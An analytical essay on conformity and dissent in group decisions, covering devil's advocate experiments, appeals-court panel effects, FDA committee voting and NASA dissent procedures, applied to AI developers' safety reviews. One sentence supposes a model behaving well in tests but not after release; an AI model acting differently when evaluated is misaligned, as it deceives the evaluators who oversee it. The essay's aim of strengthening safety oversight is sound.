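Most participants in these experiments were strangers. Colleagues might find it easier to disagree because they trust one another, or harder because they value the relationship, and Franzen and Mader list this as an open question. In a 2019 replication of Asch's experiment in Bosnia and Herzegovina, included in *A Systematic Review of Research on Conformity*, students went along with the majority more often when it belonged to their own group, which suggests that colleagues may conform more.

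A one-hour experiment with strangers also leaves out the long-term effects of dissent, because the subjects don't have to work together afterward. In a company, contradicting colleagues can cause years of awkwardness, but it can also give someone a lasting reputation for having been right.

Of these experiments, only Milgram's had someone in charge. *Incentives for Conformity and Anticonformity* (Dvorak, Fischbacher and Schmelz, 2020) shows in a theoretical model that a boss can make people more or less conformist, depending on what they expect from those who judge them. People have a reason to conform if they might be punished and to stand out if they might be rewarded. A manager who decides on promotions can both punish and reward. If she rewards people for standing out, she may also get objections from staff who mainly want her to notice them.

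The tasks with lines, urns and invented candidates also had right answers that the researchers knew. Sunstein deliberately concentrates on such questions, reasoning that groups that fail on simple matters of fact will probably fail on harder ones too. That is plausible, but the same remedies may not work on the harder ones. He quotes Daniel Gigone and Reid Hastie, who found that groups tend to perform only at the level of their average member when a solution is not easy to demonstrate. An evaluator who suspects that a model's good behaviour in tests won't last after release may therefore persuade nobody, even if her colleagues listen carefully.

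## Experiments on appointed critics and sincere dissenters

The ally who disagreed with the majority in Asch's experiment was following instructions, but the subjects thought he was another student saying what he saw. By contrast, everyone in a company knows that the members of a decision red team object because that is their job, so colleagues may take their objections less seriously than the same words from someone who chose to speak.

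Most of the relevant experiments use a devil's advocate, a person assigned to argue against a proposal regardless of their own views. In *How to Make the Best Decisions* (Spirituality & Health, 2018), Charlan Nemeth, a Berkeley psychologist and prominent critic of the technique, traces it to the Catholic Church. From 1587, the Church had someone argue against each candidate for sainthood, for instance by claiming that the candidate's miracles were fraudulent.

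### Identical arguments, different speakers

In an experiment that began in 1998, Nemeth had participants discuss a personal-injury case by computer in groups of four, separated by partitions. They had to agree on compensation for pain and suffering, and all initially favoured less than $150,000. Nemeth's team had written in advance every message that seemed to come from the other members. For some participants, all the messages favoured a low award. For the rest, one member argued for a high award, either as a personal opinion or because the experimenter had asked for a devil's advocate. The dissenter's arguments were the same either way.

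Afterwards the participants listed their thoughts about the case. Those who had faced a dissenter they took to be sincere generally produced the most thoughts of their own, and they considered both sides. Those who had faced a devil's advocate came up with more reasons for the view they already held, and Nemeth concludes that they seemed to be convincing themselves they had been right. But she compares this group with people who faced a sincere dissenter, so the result doesn't establish that a devil's advocate is worse than no critic.

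Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, tested whether people discount a devil's advocate because they don't know what she really thinks. Groups of four discussed a management problem for eight rounds. In every group that had a dissenter, a confederate typed the same scripted objections. In one version she was simply a dissenter. In three others she was a devil's advocate, and the group either didn't know her real opinion, knew that she disagreed with her objections, or knew that she agreed with them. Participants then suggested as many solutions as they could. Those who had faced the plain dissenter suggested more, and did better on a measure that combined quantity with quality. What the group knew about the devil's advocate's opinion made no difference.

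This result is discouraging for red teams. Everyone knew that one devil's advocate believed her own argument, and she differed from the plain dissenter only in that someone had asked her to object. In this experiment, her known sincerity did not make up for the assignment, so a company may not avoid the problem by filling its red team with people who really doubt the safety case.

Neither experiment measured whether a group reached the right decision. Someone who has considered both sides can still choose badly, and a long list of solutions may not contain a good one. Nemeth's account gives the direction of the results but not their size. More importantly for Sunstein's argument, the scripts removed any difference in what the critics knew. Even the "authentic" dissenter in the management experiment was a confederate, so the results concern how people react to a critic they believe to be sincere.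 They don't show whether a sincere critic or an appointed one would find more faults in a company's risk assessment.

### Groups that really disagree

In *Productive conflict in group decision making*, Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey (2002) put 201 employees and managers into groups of three. In some groups all three members favoured the same option, and in others they split two to one. Some groups of each kind also used a devil's advocate. The researchers then looked at whether the groups sought information that supported the option they already preferred.

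Frey and Schulz-Hardt (2001) report that contrived dissent from a devil's advocate reduced this bias, but by less than genuine dissent did. Confidence explained part of the effect, presumably because people who know that a colleague disagrees are less sure of their choice and keep looking. Frey and Schulz-Hardt also found a stronger bias in groups with a directive leader, and in groups under pressure to justify a decision that might prove objectively wrong. A safety review before a launch could easily have both a directive leader and that pressure.

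A more even search is useful only if it leads to better decisions. Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues (2006) measured decisions in *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations*. They also wanted people to argue face to face, since reading a dissenting opinion may not have the same effect as debating the person who holds it. Groups of three students acted as a committee hiring one of four airline pilots. The best candidate had seven good points and three bad ones, while each of the others had four good and six bad. But the researchers divided the facts so that each student saw three good and three bad points for the best candidate, and four good and two bad for each of the others.

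The students wrote down their preferences before meeting, and the researchers used these to form the groups. The table covers the 135 groups the researchers analysed.

| Members' preferences before the discussion | Groups that chose the best candidate |
|---|---|
| All three favoured the same wrong candidate | 2 of 28 (7%) |
| They disagreed, and all were wrong | 12 of 46 (26%) |
| They disagreed, and one was right | 26 of 42 (62%) |
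| No hidden profile: everyone had read all the facts | 19 of 19 (100%) |

The groups that disagreed talked for about 26 minutes on average, compared with 15 for those that agreed, and mentioned 71% of the facts rather than 54%. One group that agreed compared preferences and hired its candidate without mentioning any facts. Disagreement seems to have helped mainly by keeping people talking until they reached the candidate whom at most one person had favoured. A lone dissenter helped as much as a three-way split.

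These results bear on a difference between Nemeth and Sunstein. Nemeth thinks dissent improves people's thinking even when the dissenter is wrong, whereas Sunstein values dissenters for what they know and sees little use in contrarians. The 26% supports Nemeth, but that evidence is fragile. If one more of the 28 groups that agreed had found the best candidate, the difference between 7% and 26% would not have been statistically significant (p would have risen from 0.04 to about 0.11). The evidence that groups do better when one of their members is right is much stronger.

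An earlier test had found no benefit from disagreement. When Stasser and Titus gave group members facts that pointed to two different wrong candidates, 12% of the groups chose the best candidate, compared with 24% when the facts all pointed to the same wrong candidate. However, at most 15 of their 57 groups ended up with the intended preferences, so there may have been too little disagreement to have an effect. The 2006 experiment solved that problem by grouping students by their stated preferences, so it could not assign them to groups entirely at random.

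The study's most useful finding for a safety review may be that giving everyone all the facts, which produced the 100% figure, worked better than any amount of disagreement. A company can't always do this, because its evaluators may not realise which of their observations matter, but circulating the full test results takes less effort than organising a dispute about them.

A company also can't readily assemble a review team whose members disagree about the model in question. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues point out that standing groups make many important decisions, that their membership can't change with every decision, and that such groups need a substitute for real dissent. The obvious substitute is a devil's advocate.

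### Evidence that an appointed critic helps

According to De Dreu and Weingart (2003), management researcher Charles Schwenk's 1990 meta-analysis of experiments found that people exposed to a devil's advocate made better judgments than people who were not. The meta-analysis also covered dialectical inquiry, in which the critic both attacks a plan and proposes an alternative. Valacich and Schwenk report in *Devil′s advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects* that past research had found both techniques improved group performance compared with relying on an expert without organised conflict.

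This is compatible with most of what Nemeth found, since a devil's advocate can be better than no critic and worse than a sincere one. The two bodies of research compare the devil's advocate with different alternatives.

Schulz-Hardt and colleagues doubt that conflict itself explains the benefits of appointing a devil's advocate. The role also gives a meeting structure, because the group has to set out a proposal, hear objections and reply. If the benefits come from that structure, a good agenda might work as well.

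Fjermestad's *Structured Conflict Approaches used in Strategic Decision Making* (2019) reviewed 52 studies from the fifty years after the first work on dialectical inquiry. The experiments, mostly with students, favoured devil's advocacy, while case and field studies of practising managers supported dialectical inquiry. Fjermestad notes that the experiments, unlike the field studies, did not include leaders. This is a large gap for anyone designing a safety review, where the critic has to persuade an executive.

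The choice between a devil's advocate and dialectical inquiry may involve a trade-off. In *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*, Stone, Sivitanides and Magro gave 25 groups a complex planning task. Groups with a devil's advocate produced better assumptions than those using dialectical inquiry but took longer to write their plans.

The most encouraging result for appointed critics comes from a hidden-profile experiment, *Uncovering Hidden Profiles*, by Brian Waddell, Michael Roberto and Sukki Yoon. Groups tried to solve a murder mystery in which each member held different clues. Roberto (2012) reports that groups with a devil's advocate performed much better than those without one. The researchers asked the devil's advocate to question assumptions, probe people's reasoning and encourage them to think differently, whereas Nemeth's argued for a fixed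 position. Such questions can bring out a fact that its owner had not thought worth mentioning, and they work even if nobody cares what the questioner believes. But the experiment had no group with a sincere dissenter for comparison.

Appointed and sincere critics may also work best together. In *The effects of authentic and contrived dissent on escalation of commitment*, Greitemeyer, Schulz-Hardt and Frey (2009) had groups of three divide money between two options over several rounds, to see whether they would keep backing a losing one. Groups that both disagreed at the outset and used a devil's advocate were less likely to do so. The appointed critic may have made it easier for the sincere one to keep objecting. A developer that has spent heavily on a model faces a similar temptation to continue with it.

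### Why people discount an assigned objection

Nemeth's explanation is that a sincere dissenter shows conviction and courage, which makes listeners consider that they may be wrong. They then look for information and weigh alternatives much as they did when first forming an opinion. With a role-player, listeners can't be sure how far the speaker believes the argument, and they have no reason to try to change the speaker's mind. They may also feel that they have considered the opposing view when they have only practised answering it.

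Some of this discounting is rational. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one risk assessment in ten has a serious flaw. A colleague speaks up 60% of the time when there is a flaw and 10% of the time when there isn't. If she objects, the chance of a flaw rises to:

(0.1 × 0.6) / (0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.1) = 40%

A devil's advocate objects every time, so his objection alone leaves the chance at 10%. His arguments may still be good, but his listeners have less reason to examine them.

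A red team could avoid this if it were allowed to report that it found nothing. Suppose that 10% of assessments are flawed, and that the team reports a serious fault in 80% of the flawed ones and 20% of the sound ones. Managers would then learn something from either result, because a reported fault would raise the chance of a flaw from 10% to about 31%, and a clean report would lower it to about 3%.

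But this logic doesn't explain all of Nemeth's results. Participants who knew that the devil's advocate believed her own argument had as much reason to take her seriously as they had with the plain dissenter, but knowing this made no difference. People apparently discount arguments from someone in an assigned role more than the evidence warrants, so they might still discount a red team's findings somewhat, even if the team is independent and has a good record.

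### What Sunstein and Hastie recommend

In *Wiser*, a book on group decisions, Sunstein and Hastie (2015) largely accept that devil's advocates are weaker than sincere dissenters. *Cass Sunstein and Reid Hastie's Wiser* (Collins, 2018) lists their remedies: leaders who ask questions and keep their own views to themselves, prompts for critical thinking, rewards for the group's success, assigned roles, changes of perspective, devil's advocates, red teams and the Delphi method.

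In *Creating contrarian teams*, an extract from their book, Sunstein and Hastie say that in theory a devil's advocate should help a great deal. They quote the psychologist Irving Janis, who credited Robert Kennedy with breaking up a premature consensus as devil's advocate during the Cuban missile crisis. But Kennedy was the Attorney General and the President's brother, so he was harder to ignore than a junior analyst would be. Sunstein and Hastie find the experimental support for devil's advocates mixed. They add that a devil's advocate has little incentive to persuade anyone, because he has done his job even if the group refutes him.

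They would rather assign people roles as experts with different knowledge. In a safety review, the chair might introduce one person as the expert on the cyber tests and another as the expert on the model's behaviour under monitoring. Each then has a reason to report what only she knows, and nobody has to pretend to disagree.

Sunstein and Hastie are more optimistic about red teams. They distinguish teams that try to defeat a plan in a simulation from teams that build the strongest case against it. They argue that even an artificial role can have a substantial effect if more than one person holds it, because several critics make the opposing view seem more credible. They think red teams work especially well when members sincerely want to find mistakes and have clear incentives to do so.

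Nemeth objects that red teaming is a stronger form of devil's advocacy and still lacks authenticity. Collins couldn't see the basis for the optimism in Sunstein and Hastie's book, which offered little evidence. In *Improving deliberation*, he accepts that red teams have some value in mock trials and war games but finds little general evidence that they improve group decisions. Sunstein and Hastie's examples of success include companies paying hackers to break into their systems. Like model red-teamers, these hackers can demonstrate what they found, so their success is weak evidence of how well a team would do at attacking the reasoning in a safety case.

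The Delphi method, which researchers at the RAND Corporation invented during the Cold War, uses no appointed critic. People give their opinions anonymously and independently, see the others' answers, and then revise their own, often over several rounds. Collins calls it "effectively a secret ballot plus reasons". The independent first round guards against informational cascades, and the anonymity guards against reputational ones. Discussion alone is often disappointing. In one experiment from the book, groups answered 66% of questions correctly after deliberating, hardly better than the 62% their average member got alone.

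What participants see between rounds matters a great deal. *The power of social influence on estimation accuracy* (2015) says the feedback can be individual estimates, summary statistics or arguments. Suppose that eight reviewers put the chance of a serious failure at 2%, and a ninth, who saw a safeguard break, puts it at 40%. The median is still 2%, so a summary that gave only the median would hide her warning. The other reviewers need to see her reason along with her number. In a small team, though, they may guess who wrote it from the technical detail.

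### The case for appointing critics anyway

In Nemeth's experiments the sincere dissenter always spoke, because the script required it. In a company, a person with doubts may stay silent, and then the realistic choice is between an appointed critic and no critic. Schwenk's comparison of those two options is the relevant evidence in that case, and it favours the devil's advocate.

The role also protects the person who holds it. Sunstein and Hastie note that a devil's advocate escapes the social pressure of rejecting the group's view, because the group has asked her to reject it. She also doesn't have to defer to what everyone else seems to know. This could matter a good deal, because people rarely volunteer awkward facts. In a study of more than 500 mock jury trials that Collins mentions, the experimenters never saw anyone offer information that went against the verdict he or she preferred.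 Nemeth's experiments don't measure the value of this protection, because a confederate reading from a script risks nothing by dissenting.

Nemeth accepts that a serious enough exercise can come close to real dissent. In an interview with Ilaria Schlitz, *Stop Playing Devil’s Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, she describes an investment firm, Finchwood Capital, where staff who have decided to buy a stock must then spend several days writing a case against the purchase and answer questions on it. She calls this "like a clone of authentic dissent". She does not compare Finchwood with firms that skip the exercise, but her approval suggests that she objects mainly to low-effort role-play. A red team that spent a week on a safety case would be closer to Finchwood's memo than to ten minutes of argument in a meeting.

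Nemeth's other favourable example is harder to reconcile with her data. After the Church abolished the post of devil's advocate in 1983, it invited the journalist Christopher Hitchens to argue against Mother Teresa's sainthood. Nemeth counts this as authentic dissent, but the Church asked Hitchens to argue for something everyone knew he believed, which is very close to the version of the devil's advocate that failed in her experiment. Perhaps the difference is that Hitchens had publicly attacked Mother Teresa before anyone invited him to. If so, a developer would do well to recruit critics from employees who have already put their objections in writing, though none of these experiments tested that.

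The experiments are good evidence that sincere dissent makes people think and search more widely than an assigned role does. They are reasonable evidence that an appointed critic is better than none, at least among students with no boss present. The case for decision red teams is much weaker because it rests mainly on analogy. None of the experiments gave several experts weeks to examine a decision, access to the underlying evidence and a reward for finding a real fault. A team like that could also run a missing test itself, and a failed test would be persuasive even to colleagues who thought the team was only doing its job.

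## Voting records of courts and expert committees

Sunstein's main evidence from outside the laboratory is the voting records of federal judges. Unlike the students in most of the experiments, these judges are experienced, have lifetime appointments and sign their decisions. He reasons that if even judges conform to their colleagues and polarize, many other groups probably do too.

### How the courts create a natural experiment

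The US courts of appeals review decisions by lower courts and federal agencies. Three judges normally hear each case, and two votes decide it. A judge who disagrees can publish a dissent. The losing side can ask the full court or the Supreme Court to review the decision, which they rarely do.

Each court assigns its judges to panels more or less at random, with small exceptions for conflicts of interest and scheduling. A conservative judge therefore sits sometimes with two other conservatives and sometimes with two liberals, and hears much the same mix of cases with each. If she votes differently with one group than with the other, her colleagues are the likely cause. Researchers use the party of the president who appointed a judge as a crude measure of the judge's views, so "Republican" and "Democrat" here mean judges appointed by presidents of those parties.

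In *Environmental Regulation, Ideology, and the D.C. Circuit*, Revesz (1997) studied the court in Washington that hears most challenges to federal environmental rules. When companies challenged a rule, panels with a Republican majority ruled against the agency more than half the time, and panels with a Democratic majority did so less than 15% of the time. Revesz also found that the ideology of a judge's colleagues predicted the judge's vote better than the judge's own ideology did. These figures come from *Ideological Voting on Federal Courts of Appeals* (Sunstein, Schkade and Ellman, 2004), which extended his work to other areas of law.

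Sunstein and colleagues collected 4,958 published decisions, with 14,874 votes, on politically contested subjects such as affirmative action, sex discrimination and campaign finance. They coded each vote as liberal or conservative. The table shows how often judges cast liberal votes in the areas where voting differed by party.

| Judge | With two Republicans | With one of each | With two Democrats |
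|---|---|---|---|
| Republican | 30% | 35% | 44% |
| Democrat | 45% | 51% | 63% |

A Democrat sitting with two Republicans votes almost exactly like a Republican sitting with two Democrats. In the environmental cases, Republicans voted against industry 27% of the time on all-Republican panels, 50% with one Democratic colleague and 63% with two. The rate for Democrats varied much less, from 63% with two Republican colleagues to 72% with two Democratic ones.

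Part of the difference between panels is simple arithmetic, because a panel with more Republicans has more conservative votes even if nobody influences anyone. To allow for this, Sunstein and colleagues took the areas where panels differed and assumed that every Republican voted liberal 34% of the time and every Democrat 50%, regardless of company. Three Republicans would then reach a liberal ruling with probability:

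3 × 0.34² × 0.66 + 0.34³ ≈ 27%

The same method gives the other predictions.

| Panel | Liberal rulings if judges voted independently | Actual liberal rulings |
|---|---|---|
| Three Republicans | 27% | 29% |
| Two Republicans, one Democrat | 34% | 36% |
| One Republican, two Democrats | 42% | 49% |
| Three Democrats | 50% | 64% |

The actual gap between all-Democratic and all-Republican panels is 35 percentage points, compared with a predicted 23. Sunstein and colleagues attribute the excess largely to group polarization. Almost all of the excess comes from panels with Democratic majorities, but the researchers warn against drawing strong conclusions from this, because judges never vote alone, so nobody knows how each would vote without colleagues.

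Another weakness is that the sample includes only published decisions, in order to exclude easy cases. Panels generally have a say in which decisions they publish, so if different kinds of panel publish different kinds of case, the published cases are not a random sample.

### Where colleagues made no difference

Panel composition had no clear effect in five areas. In three of them, Democratic and Republican appointees did not differ much: criminal appeals, claims that the government had taken private property without compensation, and claims that Congress had exceeded its power to regulate commerce. Democratic appointees voted to uphold Congress's commerce laws over 99% of the time and Republican appointees 95%. Either the judges agreed on these issues or Supreme Court precedent left them little room to disagree.

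The other two areas were abortion and capital punishment, where Republican and Democratic judges voted differently but their colleagues' party had little effect on their votes. Republicans cast pro-choice votes 50% of the time on all-Republican panels and 53% when sitting with two Democrats. Democrats did so 73% of the time on all-Democratic panels and 68% when sitting with two Republicans. Sunstein and colleagues suggest that judges' convictions on these subjects are too strong for colleagues to shift. They offer this explanation after seeing the results and have no separate measure of conviction.

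If they are right, evaluators in a safety review are most likely to drop tentative doubts. An evaluator who is certain that a model is dangerous will probably say so whoever is in the room. One who merely finds a test result odd is more like a judge in an ordinary discrimination case, and may let it go if two colleagues seem satisfied.

Judges have practical reasons not to dissent. A dissent takes time to write, rarely changes the result, and can strain relations with people the judge may work beside for decades. Sunstein and colleagues mention an informal bargain in which judges dissent from each other's opinions only when they disagree very strongly. They call the resulting vote a "collegial concurrence". The judge may have been persuaded or may have decided that dissent is not worth the trouble, and the data cannot distinguish the two.

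Panel composition mattered even though every panel had heard lawyers argue both sides. Likewise, a decision red team's good argument against a release may not be enough if everyone at the company who then discusses it started out in favour.

### Information, threat or compromise

An outnumbered judge can influence her colleagues as well as give in to them. She may supply an argument or a precedent they had missed, or threaten to expose a departure from the law. Alternatively, the panel may compromise with her because her preferences differ. The difference matters when choosing members of a review group, because a cautious reviewer who supplies information will mainly change decisions that the evidence doesn't support. If the group only compromises with her preferences, she will make every decision more cautious, including the sound ones.

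Cross and Tiller (1998), in *Judicial Partisanship and Obedience to Legal Doctrine*, tried to separate these readings using the *Chevron* doctrine. This 1984 Supreme Court rule, which the Court abandoned in 2024, required judges to accept a federal agency's reasonable interpretation of an ambiguous law. Cross and Tiller examined about 170 D.C. Circuit decisions from 1991 to 1995 to determine whether the panel had deferred to the agency and whether deferring would have suited the politics of the panel's majority.

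| Panel | Deferred when this suited the majority | Deferred when this did not suit the majority |
|---|---|---|
| All three judges from one party | 10 of 14 (71%) | 7 of 21 (33%) |
| Two from one party, one from the other | 37 of 44 (84%) | 47 of 76 (62%) |

When the doctrine went against the majority's politics, panels were almost twice as likely to follow it if one judge came from the other party. Cross and Tiller call this judge a whistleblower, someone who can point out that the majority is bending the law. She had no formal power to change the result, because the other two judges could outvote her.

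The left-hand column covers cases in which the lone judge would have preferred the panel not to defer, but the doctrine gave her no support. If majorities simply compromised with her, divided panels should have deferred less often than unified ones. An effect as large as the one in the right-hand column would have lowered the rate from the unified panels' 71% to about 42%. Divided panels instead deferred 84% of the time, and the difference from 71% was not statistically significant. With only 14 unified panels in that column, some compromise can't be ruled out, but the result suggests that the lone judge had more influence when the law was on her side.

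Sunstein and colleagues misreport this study. They give 33% as the rate at which all-Republican panels upheld agencies they might be expected to oppose, and present the left-hand column as the record of Democratic panels, but Cross and Tiller's figures combine both parties. Cross and Tiller had too few all-Democratic panels to judge separately, and in their statistical model neither party was more faithful to the doctrine. A later article by Sunstein and a colleague, *Depoliticizing Administrative Law* (2009), describes all-Democratic panels as especially likely to strike down conservative decisions under George W. Bush, so unified panels of either party can go to extremes.

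The lone judge might influence her colleagues by informing them or by threatening to expose them. Cross and Tiller doubt that fear of reversal explains much of this influence. The Supreme Court reviews few cases, and in those years it had a Republican majority, so Republican panels had little reason to fear it when they reached conservative results. These panels often deferred to liberal agency decisions anyway. Cross and Tiller think the lone judge more often makes her colleagues notice that they have been rationalising. If judges feared that politicians would overrule them, their votes might depend on which party controlled Congress or the presidency. Revesz (2001), in *Congressional Influence on Judicial Behavior?*, found no significant sign of this in the D.C. Circuit's votes on health and safety.

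Other scholars give the higher court a larger role. The legal scholar Pauline Kim argued that panel members adjust their votes to what the full bench of their court would want. Linkous and Tiller, in *Panel Effects, Whistleblowing Theory, and the Role of Legal Doctrine*, reply that she neglects how legal doctrine itself constrains a majority. *Signaling and Counter-Signaling in the Judicial Hierarchy* (2016) examines dissents that lead a full bench to review a panel's decision. According to the theory behind it, a dissent carries the most weight when the dissenter usually agrees with the majority. Likewise, in a company, an objection from someone who normally supports releases should count for more than one from someone who objects often.

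Judges can also write dissents for readers outside the court. Larsen and Devins (2026) ask whether appeals judges now write separate opinions to show loyalty to a partisan team. If some do, their opinions may reveal more about their allegiances than about the case. Sunstein and colleagues' data end in 2002, so the data can't show whether any such shift has changed how panels behave.

Reading the opinions as well as counting the votes would help to separate compromise from persuasion. A lone judge may vote with the majority in return for a narrower ruling, which would look like surrender in the voting data. Even then, it would be hard to tell whether she had improved the decision. Votes show that colleagues influence one another, but there is no agreed standard for whether an affirmative action case was decided correctly. Cross and Tiller come closest to one by measuring whether judges followed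 a rule, but the rule allowed judges to reject an unreasonable interpretation, so some refusals to defer were presumably correct.

### Advisory committees on drugs and medical devices

Committees that advise the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) are closer to a safety review. The agency convenes outside experts when it finds a new drug or medical device hard to evaluate. They read the trial data and question the company and the agency's staff. They then discuss the evidence, usually for a day, and vote on questions such as whether the product is safe. Their advice isn't binding, but the agency usually follows it, especially when the vote is unanimous. *Incentivizing Information Exchange Within Groups*, a study of these committees, found that the agency followed 82% of majority recommendations and 97% of unanimous ones. A unanimous vote could therefore mislead the agency if members reached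 it by following each other.

Until 2007, members of FDA advisory committees generally voted aloud in turn and explained their votes, so later voters heard earlier votes and the reasons for them. On 1 August that year, the FDA switched to simultaneous voting, citing research on herding. Members now vote by pressing buttons, and they reveal and explain their individual votes only after the tally.

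Newham and Midjord (2019), in *Do Expert Panelists Herd?*, used the switch to estimate a model of how each expert weighs a private assessment against earlier votes. They estimate that about half the experts were willing to vote against their own assessment if earlier votes went the other way, and that 9% of sequential votes went against the voter's own assessment for this reason. The second figure is much lower because an expert who is willing to follow the others often agrees with them already. In a committee of twelve, 9% is about one vote per question, which could easily turn a split vote into a unanimous one.

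Temporary members were more prone to herding than regular ones. A company that brings outsiders into a review for a fresh view might therefore ask for their verdicts before they hear from the permanent staff. The herding estimates depend on the model being roughly right, because nobody observed herding directly.

*Incentivizing Information Exchange Within Groups* covers 1,091 votes at 563 meetings from 1999 to 2016. The share of unanimous votes fell from about 45% before the switch to 26% after it. Adjusted for differences in the products, questions and members, the estimated fall was smaller, from 45% to 32%.

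They argue that herding is only part of the explanation. A member who must vote at the same time as everyone else has more reason to find out what her colleagues know than one who can listen passively and hear other votes before casting her own. Transcripts from after the switch fit this account. Members spoke for more equal lengths of time, and the share of questions addressed to a fellow member by name rose from 8.0% to 9.9%.

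The researchers also used software that places words with similar meanings close together, and measured how widely the words in each meeting were spread. The spread increased after 2007 and statistically accounted for about half the fall in unanimity. However, a conversation can cover many subjects without turning up anything useful, and anything else that broadened discussion after 2007 would also look like an effect of the voting rule.

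Unlike the court studies, this one has a rough check on accuracy. The researchers followed 215 new drugs that a committee recommended and the FDA approved, to see which later had problems. A boxed warning is the FDA's most serious warning on a drug's label.

| What happened after approval | Sequential voting | Simultaneous voting |
|---|---|---|
| Withdrawn because of safety or efficacy | 6 of 70 (8.6%) | 5 of 145 (3.4%) |
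| Received a first boxed warning | 14 of 43 (32.6%) | 6 of 68 (8.8%) |
| Received a stricter boxed warning | 6 of 27 (22.2%) | 14 of 77 (18.2%) |

Committees recommended 72% of drugs after the switch and 67% before, so they did not achieve this by turning more drugs down. But the later drugs had been on the market for less time, so their problems had less time to appear. After adjustment for this, only the fall in first boxed warnings was statistically significant.

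Even that result may reflect earlier warnings from the FDA, which decides what goes on a drug's label. The table implies that 39% of the drugs had a boxed warning from the day of approval under sequential voting, and 53% under simultaneous voting, so fewer may have needed one later. Better committee discussions could have prompted the FDA to add more warnings at approval, but so could the new drug-safety powers Congress gave it in 2007. All the committees switched at the same time, so the researchers had no control group that kept the old rule. They also could not count good drugs that committees wrongly rejected, because those rarely reach the market.

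The evidence is therefore good that simultaneous voting reduces unanimity, but only suggestive that it makes decisions safer. Companies could still adopt it easily. The researchers caution that the experts don't work for the FDA, whereas members of a company's permanent committee have careers and working relationships to protect. They think this might make simultaneous voting more valuable in a company, because members risk more by disagreeing, but they had no data on this.

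Committees that vote simultaneously also need time for discussion. Canen and Iaryczower (2024), in *Innovation Adoption by Committee*, modelled FDA committee meetings between 2007 and 2020 and estimated that cutting discussion time would generally make recommendations much less accurate. Most committees behaved as if ending questions required unanimous or nearly unanimous consent, which makes it hard to silence a dissenter. These findings support giving a doubtful reviewer time to ask questions. However, the model assumes that members have no private information and learn only from the answers they all hear, so it cannot show whether members withhold what they know.

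### Who speaks first

When committee members vote simultaneously, they can't see each other's votes, but they can still be influenced by what others say beforehand. *Does Seating Location Impact Voting Behavior* examined meetings of an FDA panel on heart and circulatory devices between 1997 and 2005. Members who spoke later because of where they sat were more likely to end up in the minority, under both sequential and simultaneous voting. A simple cascade would produce the opposite pattern, because later voters would join the majority. However, the study excluded unanimous votes, in which everyone may have followed the first speakers. One plausible interpretation is that early speakers shape the majority's view, and later speakers who disagree speak too late to change it.

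US Supreme Court justices speak and vote in descending order of seniority, starting with the Chief Justice, according to the federal judiciary's guide to the Court's procedures. Sunstein says the Court votes in the reverse order so that junior justices don't simply follow senior ones, and he cites it as an example of a body that guards against undue influence. William Rehnquist, a former Chief Justice, wrote that he had never seen the junior justice vote first and called the story a myth.

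Having junior people speak first may still be a good idea for a company, where a junior evaluator has more to fear from contradicting an executive than a justice with life tenure has from contradicting the Chief Justice. But if early speakers shape the majority's view, going first would also give the junior evaluator more influence over later speakers, whether or not she is right. Having everyone write down their views independently in a first round, as in the Delphi method, would protect her without having anyone speak first.

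## Dissent procedures in spaceflight, nuclear regulation and intelligence

AI developers settle disagreements through a chain of command, under a deadline, and often before anyone fully understands the technology, whereas judges and advisory committees vote. Space agencies, nuclear regulators and intelligence services work in much the same way as AI developers, and some of them have formal procedures for dissent.

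In a hierarchy, a concern can come to nothing in three ways:

- nobody who has it speaks up;
- someone speaks up, but the concern doesn't reach the person who decides;
- the person who decides hears it and overrules it.

Sunstein's advice to seek dissent directly addresses cases where people stay silent or their warnings don't reach the decision-maker. It helps less once the decision-maker has heard an objection, because overruling it may be right.

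### Challenger and Columbia

Engineers objected before NASA launched the space shuttle Challenger in 1986, so silence alone can't explain the loss of the shuttle and its crew. The Rogers Commission, which investigated the accident, described a "silent safety" system in which budget cuts had left the safety staff short of resources, people, independence and authority. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board recalled that finding in 2003, after NASA lost a second shuttle. The Board had expected to find a vigorous safety organisation by then, but found managers and engineers who were overconfident and often bureaucratic.

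During Columbia's launch, a piece of insulating foam struck the left wing. Engineers wanted American spy satellites to photograph the wing in orbit. According to the Board's account, reprinted by Spaceflight Now, NASA engineers or managers made three separate requests for images, and NASA had at least eight other "missed opportunities" to discover the damage. *Columbia Report Faults NASA Culture, Government Oversight* describes one of these, four days into the 16-day flight, when the engineer Rodney Rocha emailed to ask whether anyone had told the crew to inspect the wing and received no reply.

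Linda Ham, one of the managers, told colleagues that she couldn't find out who had asked for the images. She then told the Defense Department's liaison that she didn't think NASA needed to pursue the request. A member of the Board later told Aerospace America that Ham and other managers had suppressed open communication. Ham thought everyone had been trying to do the right thing with the best information they had. Both accounts could be true, since it is hard for a manager to judge a request without knowing who made it or why.

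The engineers had voiced their concern, but the reasons for it didn't make it up the hierarchy. They were asking for evidence and had not yet concluded that the wing was broken. Managers refused the request, so they never got the pictures that might have shown who was right. The closest equivalent in a safety review is an evaluator who asks for another week of testing and doesn't get it.

### The process NASA built

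In *CAIB recommendations* (2003), the Columbia Accident Investigation Board told NASA to establish an independent technical authority to control the shuttle's specifications and requirements, and any waivers from them.

In its current governance policy, NASA (2023) separates the people who run a programme from those who judge its risks. Programme managers answer for the programme's success, including its cost and schedule. Technical authorities for engineering, safety and health oversee the same work, but NASA appoints and funds them separately. Nobody may accept a safety risk unless the relevant technical authorities formally agree that it is acceptable. When human safety is at stake, the people who would bear the risk, or their official representatives, must also agree to it.

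A programme needs the consent of its technical authorities, so they have more than a right to speak. They also depend less on the goodwill of the managers they contradict. However, the same policy encourages staff to take appropriate risks and aims to increase "decision velocity", so technical authorities still face some pressure to move quickly.

Any employee can also use a process called Formal Dissent. In a presentation on the subject, NASA (2023) defines it as a substantive disagreement with a decision or action that a person thinks is against NASA's interests, and that is important enough for higher management to review promptly. Two older documents, NASA's *Dissenting Opinion Process* and NASA's *Dissenting Opinion FAQs*, explain how an earlier version worked:

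1. The dissenter tells the team leader or the chair of the meeting about the concern and the reasons for it, normally before the decision.
2. The dissenter and the manager prepare a joint memo and notify higher management. If the matter is urgent, they present it together in person.
3. The higher-level manager records a decision on the memo and returns it to the dissenter. The memo becomes part of the project's record.
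4. A dissatisfied dissenter may appeal to the next level, and eventually to NASA's Administrator. The manager must support the right to do so.

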